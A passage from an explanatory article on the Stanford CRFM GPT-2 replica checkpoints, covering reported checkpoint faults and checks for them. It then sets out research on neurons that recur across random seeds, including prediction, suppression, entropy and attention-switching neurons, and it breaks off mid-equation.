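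The same update replaced the main-branch weights of small-a and medium-a, which the team had uploaded in the same order, so they probably had the same problem. It also changed the file on medium-b's main branch that identifies the latest step. Medium-c's main branch already had the 400,000-step weights before the update, so a study that loaded several replicas in the spring of 2022 could have compared finished models with unfinished ones. The remaining five repositories need a separate check.

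The change would not affect a study that named the branches it used. But if a study from early 2022 doesn't give a step, its results may not describe the finished models. Copies that people downloaded at the time and kept still have the old weights.

### The reported fault in medium-a

Michaelov and colleagues left medium-a out of their analysis because of "a known issue". They don't describe it, but they cite a 2023 report by R. D. Hawkins in the Mistral project's public issue list, titled "arwen is checkpoint progression outlier?" (Arwen is the project's name for medium-a). The title suggests that medium-a's checkpoints change differently during training from those of the other medium runs, but Hawkins phrased it as a question, and the difference isn't clear from the title.

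There are at least two possible causes. The run itself may have gone differently, in which case the finished model could be unusual too. Or the run may have been normal while some uploaded files have the wrong step number or contents, in which case the finished model could be fine. The training loss history could help tell these apart, because it comes from the run and doesn't depend on which weights CRFM later put on which branch.

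It is also unclear whether CRFM repaired the fault. In spring 2024, the latest commit on the main branch of Stanford CRFM's *arwen-gpt2-medium-x21* was still the update to step 400,000, which predated Hawkins's report, but a repair to individual checkpoint branches would not appear there. Michaelov and colleagues still avoided the model in 2025, so it is safest to assume that the fault remains. The fault also matters for the neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues, which included medium-a.

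Michaelov and colleagues dropped small-a as well and used seeds 49, 81, 343 and 777 for both sizes. The issue they cite concerns only the medium model, so their choice is not evidence that small-a is faulty. They presumably dropped it to keep the seeds the same.

### The outlying checkpoint of medium-b

Michaelov and colleagues compared each checkpoint's word probabilities with simpler statistics, such as how common each word is. The four medium runs mostly agreed closely, but a single checkpoint, medium-b at step 256,000, made their averages much less certain near the end of training.

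One bad value out of four is enough to do this. Suppose three runs give the same result and the fourth differs by an amount $d$. The mean moves by $d/4$, the standard deviation is $d/2$, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends

$$3.18 \times \frac{d/2}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.8\,d$$

on each side of the mean, where 3.18 is the multiplier for a sample of four. A plot of the averages alone could easily give the impression that the medium runs drift apart late in training.

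The paper doesn't explain what went wrong with this checkpoint or establish how many others have the same problem. The nearest steps it analysed were 128,000 and 400,000, and any of the 270 other checkpoints saved between them could be affected. If steps 255,000 and 257,000 are normal, the file is most likely damaged or mislabelled. If they are also unusual, medium-b probably went through a temporary disturbance during training.

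### Checks before using a checkpoint

These checks are cheap compared with most experiments on the models, and they would catch the faults described above:

- Read the step number in `trainer_state.json` and make sure it matches the branch. This matters most for old downloads and for anything from a main branch.
- Compare the branch's configuration file with the one on the main branch, particularly the two attention options, and run the model in 32 bits.
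- Measure the loss on text from outside OpenWebText, using the same text for the checkpoint, the steps on either side of it and the same step in the other runs of that size. The loss at step 0 should be close to 10.8. Losses on single tokens vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 3, so an average over 100,000 tokens is uncertain by about 0.01.
- Compare that loss with the training loss recorded around the same step. The two won't match exactly, because training uses dropout and different text, but a large gap suggests a bad file or the wrong attention formula.
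- Repeat any analysis of the medium models without medium-a, and report results for each seed as well as the average.

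## How many neurons recur across random seeds?

Gurnee and colleagues found that about one neuron in 80 in medium-a, and one in 24 in small-a, has a close counterpart in the other finished runs of its size. They compared every neuron of one replica with every neuron of four others. The figures depend on the researchers' cut-off for a close counterpart. A neuron without one may still carry information that the other runs represent differently.

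### The universality hypothesis

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents as a direction in its activations, and a circuit is a group of features connected by the model's weights. In 2020 Chris Olah and co-workers proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models learn analogous features and circuits, as one of three speculative claims about neural networks.

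If different models are largely alike inside, a careful study of one would carry over to others, and researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits to use when studying a new model. If every model is different inside, Gurnee and colleagues argue, researchers should put less manual labour into the small details of one model and more effort into automated methods. The evidence before their study was mixed. Some researchers found very little similarity between vision networks with different starting weights. Others joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple linear map and lost little performance. In small networks trained on simple tasks, researchers had found several different algorithms for the same task.

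Two models can match in their predictions, in the steps that produce them, in the information they hold along the way, or in what their individual parts do. Gurnee and colleagues tested for the last kind of match, a demanding standard, by comparing individual neurons.

Recurring neurons are easiest to find in models that differ only in their random seed. The replicas of one size have the same design, corpus and training settings, so neurons that don't recur among them are unlikely to recur in a model with a different design or training text. The researchers wanted a rough bound on how much similarity to expect across larger changes. The five replicas also share a tokenizer, so they split a document into the same tokens and their activations can be compared token by token. Models with different vocabularies split text in different places, which makes the comparison much harder.

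### Matching neurons by their activations

To find counterparts, the researchers ran the same 100 million tokens through all five models in sequences of 512 tokens. The text came from the test set of the Pile, EleutherAI's large public mixture of texts. They left out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each sequence.

Each neuron then has a list of about 100 million activations, one per token. Two neurons that respond to the same inputs have lists that rise and fall together, which the Pearson correlation measures:

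$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v^i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in run a, $v^j$ is that of neuron $j$ in another run $m$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means one neuron's activations are an exact rescaling of the other's, apart from a constant shift, and 0 means they have no linear relation. If a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 3 and 1 on four tokens and a neuron in another run has 0, 1, 4 and 0, their correlation is 0.87. Both respond mainly to the third token and differ a little on the others.

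The researchers correlated each of the 98,304 neurons in medium-a with each of the 98,304 in medium-b, which makes 9.7 billion pairs, and did the same for medium-c, medium-d and medium-e. For each neuron in medium-a, they kept the highest correlation in each of the four other runs, regardless of layer.

The matching is fairly loose. Two neurons in medium-a can have the same best match in medium-b, and a neuron's matches in different runs may not closely resemble each other. If a neuron correlates at 0.8 with its matches in both medium-b and medium-c, the correlation between those two matches could be as low as 0.8² − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28. Two highly correlated neurons can also respond differently to rare inputs, because common responses make up most of each neuron's list of activations.

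### The rotated baseline and excess correlation

The best match among 98,304 candidates will correlate fairly well with a neuron even if the two have no special relation. All five models learned from the same text, so they probably all track obvious properties such as a token's position in the sequence. Even an arbitrary mixture of neurons in medium-b will correlate with some of these properties. The highest correlation alone therefore can't show whether the individual neuron matters.

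For a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other run by a square matrix of random Gaussian numbers. In a medium model, this turns a layer's 4,096 neurons into 4,096 random mixtures. The operation is roughly a rotation, so the mixtures hold the same information along different axes. They then found the best match among the mixtures.

The comparison is useful because the GELU function acts on each neuron separately, which could make the neurons' own axes special. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. If training had no preference for these axes, real neurons would match no better than random mixtures do. The excess correlation of a neuron is the average advantage of the real neurons over the four other runs:

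$$\varrho = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(r_m - s_m\right)$$

Here $m$ ranges over the runs b, c, d and e, $r_m$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron of run $m$, and $s_m$ is its highest correlation with any of that run's random mixtures. The example below uses invented numbers for one neuron in medium-a.

| Compared with | Best match among neurons | Best match among mixtures | Difference |
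|---|---|---|---|
| medium-b | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| medium-c | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| medium-d | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| medium-e | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The neuron has an excess correlation of 0.58, so it is universal under Gurnee and colleagues' definition, which requires a score above 0.5. Because the score is an average, a neuron can also pass without a counterpart in every run. With the same baselines, best matches of 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.30 give 0.56, which passes. Best matches of 0.82, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.35 give 0.48, which fails even though three runs contain a good match.

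The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5, and the choice has a large effect on the count. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied almost the same measure to the five small replicas, using 5 million tokens of text. At step 300,000, 11.33% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6, so each increase of 0.1 roughly halved the share.

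These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones below, because Nandan and colleagues compared small-a with each of the other four runs and averaged the four shares. Some of their activations may also come from models running with the wrong attention formula, because Hugging Face's library probably ignored the layer scaling by default in 2025, when they did the work.

### Correlating without storing the activations

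A direct calculation would record every activation and then compare the lists. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that storing the activations of two models would take 36 petabytes, which is about a thousand times too high. Two medium models have 196,608 neurons, so 100 million tokens give 19.7 trillion activations. At two bytes each, these take up 39 terabytes, or 36 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 10% more than a terabyte). The paper probably gives the wrong unit. In 32-bit numbers, the format it lists for the GPT-2 models, the total would be 79 terabytes, still a lot of data for one pair of runs.

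The researchers avoided storing any of it by rewriting the correlation in terms of running totals:

$$\rho = \frac{P/n - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{\sqrt{X/n - \bar{x}^2}\,\sqrt{Y/n - \bar{y}^2}}$$

$P$ is the sum of the products of the two neurons' activations, $X$ and $Y$ are the sums of their squares, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means, and $n$ is the number of tokens. For the two short lists above, $P$ is 12, $X$ is 10, $Y$ is 17, the means are 1 and 1.25, and $n$ is 4. The correlation is then (3 − 1.25) / (√1.5 × √2.6875) = 0.87, as before. The program needs only one pass over the tokens to compute these totals. It runs both models on a batch of text, adds the results to the totals and discards the activations.

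For each pair of models, the program stores every neuron's mean and sum of squares, along with a table of the sums of products for every pair of neurons, one from each model. For two medium models, the table has 9.7 billion entries and takes about 39 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Its size doesn't depend on the amount of text, but it grows with the square of the number of neurons, so this method needs a lot of memory for large models.

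### The counts

The researchers repeated the experiment on small-a and on Pythia-160M, a model from EleutherAI's Pythia suite. They give a count only for medium-a, so the other two counts below are their percentages multiplied by the number of neurons in each model.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-a | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| small-a | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
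| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The paper reports that 1.23% of medium-a's neurons are universal, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%. The difference is about 44 neurons and does not affect the argument. More strikingly, small-a has more universal neurons than medium-a, although it has only three eighths as many neurons in total.

The four comparisons mostly agree. For each neuron in medium-a, Gurnee and colleagues took the score of its best match in each of the four other runs and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The second average is more informative, because most neurons have no close match in any run and so have little room to vary. A neuron with counterparts in three runs and none in the fourth would have a difference of 0.5 or more, so such neurons must be uncommon, and a neuron that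 recurs in one other run usually recurs in all of them.

Best matches also tend to lie at a similar depth, even though the search covered every layer and could have matched a neuron in layer 3 of medium-a with one in layer 20 of medium-b. This suggests that neurons have functions specific to a particular stage of the calculation. The pattern could also reduce the computation needed for larger studies. Gurnee and colleagues suggest correlating only neurons in adjacent layers. For a medium model, comparing only the same and neighbouring layers would leave 70 of the 576 layer pairs.

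### Why the small model stands out

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. They point to a 2023 study in which larger models had fewer neurons that could be explained well in ordinary language.

At least two influences must affect the share of recurring neurons, because neither size nor training recipe alone explains the differences between models. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as small-a, and the same width, but its share is less than a third as high. Medium-a had the same corpus and dropout as small-a, yet its share is close to Pythia's. Something in the GPT-2 recipe might raise the share while a larger size lowers it, in which case medium-a and Pythia-160M have similar shares by coincidence. Candidates include the training text, dropout and the method of encoding positions, since Pythia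 differed in all three.

The measure might also favour small models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the excess correlation subtracts a baseline, a maximum that may grow with model size. Suppose a neuron's best match averages 0.74 in both the small and medium models, but the baseline is 0.20 in the small model and 0.26 in the medium one. The excess would be 0.54 and 0.48 respectively, and only the small model's neuron would count as universal. Shi and colleagues propose using a baseline that stays fixed across sizes, but they haven't tested it.

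There are two reasons to doubt that this accounts for most of the gap. First, if chance correlations were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of $N$ would grow roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so going from 36,864 candidates to 98,304 would raise it by only about 5%. Second, Gurnee and colleagues plotted the distributions of the best matches, the baselines and the excess correlations, and those of medium-a and Pythia-160M were almost identical, with small-a as the outlier. Since Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as small-a, the baseline doesn't seem to follow the number of neurons.

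Near-duplicate neurons might explain part of the difference. The weights of neurons in small-a are more similar to one another than those in medium-a. The matching isn't one-to-one, so three similar neurons in small-a can all match the same neuron in small-b and add three to the count. Letting each neuron serve as a match only once would show how much of the 4.16% comes from such duplicates, but not why the small model has more of them.

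### The reference run for the medium models

Medium-a is Arwen, and every correlation that Gurnee and colleagues computed for the medium models involves it. This run has a reported checkpoint fault, and Michaelov and colleagues later excluded it. Gurnee and colleagues almost certainly used Arwen's final weights, since they don't mention a training step and Stanford CRFM had put the finished model on the main branch by then.

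If the fault affects only some intermediate checkpoints, the count of 1,253 is unaffected. If the training run itself was unusual, medium-a's neurons would probably match those in the other runs less well than a normal model's. The true share for GPT-2 medium would then be higher than 1.27%, and some of the gap between the two model sizes would come from the choice of reference run.

The close agreement between the four comparisons can't rule this out, because an unusual medium-a would lower all four together. Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' output weights in all five medium models and found a very similar pattern across the layers in every seed, so the finished medium-a can't be grossly abnormal. But this analysis used statistics for whole layers and could have missed a difference in individual neurons.

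The count of 1,253 neurons is more reliable than the percentage, because a damaged run might lose neurons that other runs have but is very unlikely to gain neurons that respond to the same tokens as neurons in four healthy runs. Repeating the count with medium-b as the reference and medium-c, medium-d and medium-e as the comparisons would settle the question and require only three tables of products.

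### Neurons, features and subspaces

Gurnee and colleagues see their low counts as further evidence that the individual neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But different runs can spread the same information over neurons in different ways, so the low counts don't show that the remaining 95% or more of neurons in each model together compute something different from the other runs.

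Suppose one model has a neuron for French text and another for capital letters, and the two properties are uncorrelated and vary equally. A second model has one neuron that responds to their sum and one that responds to their difference. Each neuron in the first model has a correlation of at most 1/√2, or 0.71, with any neuron in the second. Subtracting a baseline of 0.22 leaves an excess of 0.49, so no neuron counts as universal. But adding and subtracting the second model's two activations recovers both properties exactly. Real neurons can't mix features as freely, since the GELU removes most negative values, but they often respond to several unrelated things.

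Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied how superposition affects the match between networks' neurons. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting each neuron take part in several. If a neuron mixes $n$ features equally, its correlation with a neuron that responds to just one of them is 1/√$n$, or 0.58 for three features. The researchers trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their starting weights and had to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both networks had learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

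They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The directions are meant to be the model's features. Comparing these directions instead of neurons sharply raised the agreement for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had learned few of the same features. Longon and colleagues found that image-recognition networks trained from different seeds also agreed better in their deep layers when compared this way. These experiments show that matching single neurons can hide agreement, but they can't show how much it hides in the replicas, where nobody knows the true features.

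Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect replacement for neurons because their features also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same Llama 3 8B activations and changed only the autoencoder's seed. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which covers Gemma 3 and Llama models, used stricter matching and found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a unique, closely aligned partner in an autoencoder with another seed, although the features' overall statistics were stable across seeds. Similarly, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that two autoencoders for Pythia-70M found different features but had some similarity in how those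 features were arranged.

Comparisons of autoencoder features across the replicas have to allow for differences between autoencoders trained on the same replica. If two autoencoders trained on small-a share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between small-a and small-b would be about as much agreement as the method can detect, and wouldn't show that the models differ by 70%. A fair test would train several autoencoders on each replica and compare the agreement between replicas with the agreement within one.

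Another option is to compare subspaces, the planes or higher-dimensional spaces that groups of directions span. Two different pairs of axes can span the same plane and so capture the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoder features that failed to recur across seeds collectively reflected low-dimensional spaces that did recur. Each autoencoder had divided those spaces differently. The features that did recur individually carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a linear autoencoder, a much simpler network. All its best solutions for a given sample use the same subspace, and the training procedure determines which coordinates describe it.

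Evidence about the subspaces of whole networks points the same way. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that earlier studies found aligned subspaces in networks with different seeds, even though the individual coordinates differed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for the replicas in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained their own GPT-style models, including five runs of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, and found that the residual stream was considerably more stable across runs than the individual attention heads. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) claims more broadly that trained weights also fall into shared subspaces, largely regardless of the starting weights. But similar weights are not the same as similar activations, and shared weight subspaces don't identify which neurons do the same job.

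Subspaces are also easier to match across models than individual neurons. Shi and colleagues rank similarity measures by strictness and show that two models can pass a loose test but fail a strict one. Two replicas trained on the same text will share some information almost regardless of how they work internally, so a subspace comparison needs a baseline, just as the neuron comparison does. One could, for instance, shuffle the tokens for one model and measure how much agreement remains.

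## What do the recurring neurons do?

Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues inspected respond to something easy to describe, such as one word, one letter or a comma just before the current token. By examining neurons' weights, they also found neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, neurons that change how confident the model is, and neurons that switch attention heads off. They showed the token-probability pattern in all five medium replicas, but the confidence neurons in only two replicas and the attention neurons in one. Later studies found confidence neurons in many other language models and corrected some of the details.

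### Rare but strong activation

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with the other neurons of the same layer in medium-a, small-a and Pythia-160M. For each neuron, they measured the weights and the pre-activation $z = w_{in} \cdot x + b_{in}$, which is the input to the GELU function.

Universal neurons usually have large weights. Because the models trained with weight decay, a neuron with large weights is probably important. Universal neurons also have a strongly negative input offset $b_{in}$, so $z$ is below zero on most tokens and the neuron is nearly inactive. The researchers described the spread of $z$ with two statistics:

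$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

Skew is positive when the extreme values are mostly high, and kurtosis is large when a few values lie very far from the mean. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and non-universal neurons are usually close to both. Universal neurons have much higher skew and kurtosis, so their $z$ is usually negative and occasionally very large.

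A neuron that detects a single rare property should have high skew and kurtosis. Suppose $z$ has one value on the 1% of tokens with the property and a lower value on all the others. Its skew is then about 10 and its kurtosis about 98. If a neuron instead adds up 100 such properties, independent and equally weighted, the skew falls to about 1 and the kurtosis to about 4, which is nearly a bell curve. But high skew and kurtosis don't prove that a neuron responds to only one property, because a neuron that responds to three unrelated rare properties would still have a skew of about 6 and a kurtosis of about 35.

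Almost all the neurons that are active on most tokens have output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, with a cosine close to −0.8. A cosine of 1 means two sets of weights point the same way, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Such a neuron partly erases the signal it responds to from the residual stream. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers, and few of them are universal. Gurnee and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

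### How the researchers labelled the neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test marks every token as having some property or not, for example whether it contains a digit or is in capitals. Some of the tests used spaCy, a program that labels grammar. The score measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the property accounts for:

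$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 for tokens with the property and 0 for the rest, $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Suppose a neuron has activations of 5 and 3 on two tokens that contain a digit, and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 on six that don't. The variance is 1 within the first group, 0.25 within the second and 2.73 over all eight tokens. The score is 1 − (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1) / 2.73 = 0.84, so whether a token contains a digit explains 84% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

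The score is the squared correlation between the neuron's activation and the label. It can be high even if the neuron also responds to something rare that the label leaves out. A neuron may also score low only because nobody wrote a test for what it responds to.

### Families of universal neurons

The table counts layers from 0, as the names of individual neurons do, so the last layer of a medium model is layer 23.

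| Family | Example | Where common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Responds to "an" | Layers 0–1 |
| Alphabet | Responds most to one letter, then to tokens that start with it | Layers 0–1, as a kind of single-token neuron |
| Previous-token | Responds when the token before contains a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | Responds according to the token's place in the sequence | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Responds to negation | Throughout the model |
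| Topic | Responds to places in Canada | No range reported |

Single-token neurons are the most common family. GPT-2's vocabulary can have four tokens for a common word: "on", "On", and a version of each with a space in front. Several neurons may respond to the same word but differ in which versions activate them most, or in whether they respond when the token is only part of a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues see these neurons as an extension of the embedding table, which apparently has too little room for all the information the model needs about each token. They found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

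The position neurons are surprising because the model already has a table of position embeddings. Previous-token neurons also seem to repeat work that attention heads can do. This redundancy complicates ablation experiments, since switching off one part may have little effect if another does the same job.

Topic neurons were the hardest to label automatically. For these, the researchers used topics they had labelled by hand and the names of the Pile's component datasets, and they expected to have missed many interpretable neurons. Some topic neurons respond to medical text, and many respond to any text that isn't English.

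Most of the labels come from medium-a, but the published position neurons come from small-a. A universal neuron's label should usually apply to the matching neurons in the other runs.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they report position features in every part of the model, along with features in the early layers that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

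### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

A neuron's direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is approximately

$$\Delta_t = u_t \cdot w_{out}$$

per unit of activation, where $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix $W_U$ for that token. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives 50,257 logit effects. The calculation ignores the final layer norm and any effect through later layers, so it is most accurate near the end of the model.

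Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of this list:

- A prediction neuron raises the logits of a few related tokens and barely changes the rest. One in medium-a raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, most of which are probably years. If such a neuron raised 350 tokens by the same amount and left the others alone, the list would have a skew of about 12 and a kurtosis of about 142.
- A suppression neuron lowers a few related tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis. The kurtosis is just as high, but the skew is negative.
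- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. It has a large variance, but its kurtosis can be low because most tokens move.

Nearly all the universal neurons in medium-a's later layers belong to one of these types. The researchers then computed the same statistics, with cosines in place of dot products, for every neuron in all five medium models. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons increase sharply at the very end. The pattern is nearly the same across the five seeds. It also appears in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one table for both embeddings and logits.

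Suppression neurons are often active when the tokens they suppress come next. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such a neuron becomes active when a year is plausible but uncertain. Several prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens, each with its own errors, could together give a better estimate than any one of them. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly. It would be consistent with the model first raising the probability of likely tokens and then lowering some of them. In 2022, Mor Geva and co-workers described MLP layers as building predictions by promoting concepts, and these results add suppression to that account.

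*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) applied the same neuron types to OLMo-7B, whose neurons multiply two signals together, and also found that prediction and suppression neurons tend to lie in the last layers. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found autoencoder features that promote or suppress large sets of tokens with the same first letter. Of the 100 tokens that one feature affected most, 98 began with R. These features act on the next token, whereas the alphabet neurons in the replicas respond to the letter of the current token.

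### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the largest weights, because weight decay penalizes large weights. Most were uninteresting and responded to the marker that opens each sequence. But L23.945, neuron 945 in layer 23 of medium-a, had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model and the smallest variance in its logit effects. Neurons in the last layer can only affect the final prediction, so it seemed strange that training preserved such large weights in one with almost no direct effect.

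The explanation lies in the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. Let $x$ be the residual stream without the neuron, and let the neuron add $a\,w$, its activation times its output weights. If $w$ has almost no effect on the logits and is uncorrelated with $x$, then

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)}}.$$

A higher activation shrinks all the logits by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the denominator, the logits become 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model is less certain, and entropy, the usual measure of this uncertainty, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. To double the denominator, the neuron's contribution must be about 1.7 times as large as the rest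 of the residual stream, which is why the neuron needs large weights.

To test this, the researchers fixed neuron L23.945's activation at various values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the layer norm's denominator and the entropy of the model's predictions, but barely changed the rank of the correct next token. The average loss could fall or rise, depending on whether the model had been overconfident or underconfident.

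Neuron L22.2882, in the layer before, has output weights almost opposite to those of L23.945, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation reduced both the denominator and the entropy. A GELU neuron's activation can hardly go below zero, so one neuron can push in only one direction, and pushing the opposite way takes a second neuron. The researchers found an even stronger pair in small-a.

They did not report this experiment for the other eight replicas. They also identified these neurons by their weights, not by high activation correlations between seeds. Setting a neuron to an artificial value shows what it can do, but not whether the model uses it this way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

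### What later studies found about entropy neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined ordinary activations and explained why the neurons have little direct effect on the logits. They found that the output matrix of OpenAI's GPT-2 small maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. These directions form an effective null space, and the six entropy neurons the researchers selected write almost entirely into it.

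They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once normally and once with the layer norm's denominator frozen. For 100 random neurons, freezing it made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, as expected if they act through the denominator. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The layer norm accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

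Dropout may be one reason for the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found a more pronounced null space in the one trained with dropout. CRFM trained the replicas with dropout, so they may be especially likely to have strong entropy neurons, though nobody has compared replicas trained with and without it.

The main entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to hedge against confident errors, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing large losses when it is confidently wrong. Repeated text is a good test because models predict it with high confidence. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and held the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions during the second occurrence by up to 70%. Removing the influence of induction heads, the attention heads that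 continue repeated text, also made the neuron much less active.

The study also identified token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions toward or away from the overall token frequencies in its training text. This is another way to regulate confidence, since common tokens are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing it. They replaced the varying denominators in OpenAI's GPT-2 models with fixed numbers, one layer norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. In the original GPT-2 medium, setting any of the three main entropy neurons to its average increased the loss. In the altered model, it had no effect. That model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its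 confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 shows that this is a misprint.)

Baroni and colleagues suspect that this overconfidence has other causes besides the loss of the entropy neurons. Their fine-tuned control, which kept its layer norms, also had weaker entropy neurons. The altered model's loss on OpenWebText was only 0.03 higher than the control's, so a model can do nearly as well without this mechanism if it has a chance to adapt.

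Large weights are an unreliable sign of an entropy neuron. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write into the null space have smaller weights than other neurons, so the search that found L23.945 would have missed them. A search for entropy neurons in the other eight replicas should therefore measure how much of each neuron's output falls in the null space.

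Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons make models less likely to copy. They gave a model a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", and then asked it to complete the same sentence. Switching off 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 made it copy slightly more often. Of the prompts where Phi-1.5 had given neither the true nor the false answer, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% when the researchers switched off random neurons. Of the prompts it had answered from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The result is consistent with these neurons having a role in repeated text, but they don't determine the outcome of most conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory.

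*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. The base and post-trained versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the study concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. This evidence is limited because the study didn't compare how active the neurons were and considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights. One of its models, Llama-3.1-8B, is also a successor to the model in which the weight criterion had failed.

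Autoencoder features can also regulate entropy. Sun and colleagues found a pair in Gemma 2 2B that point in opposite directions in the null space and whose combined activation correlates strongly with the model's entropy. Removing the direction lowered the entropy, but much less when they froze the model's normalization. Other features in the null space had little effect on entropy.

### Neurons that switch off attention heads

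An attention head's weights always add up to one, so a head can't ignore every token. Models often work around this by putting most of a head's attention on the first token. In medium-a, this token is the same marker in every text, and in the median head its contribution to the output is 19.4 times smaller than an average token's. If a head raises its attention to the marker from 50% to 90%, the share left for other tokens falls from 50% to 10%, and the head's output shrinks to about a fifth.

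Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this with the score

$$h = w_{out}^{T}\,W_Q^{T}\,k_{first}$$

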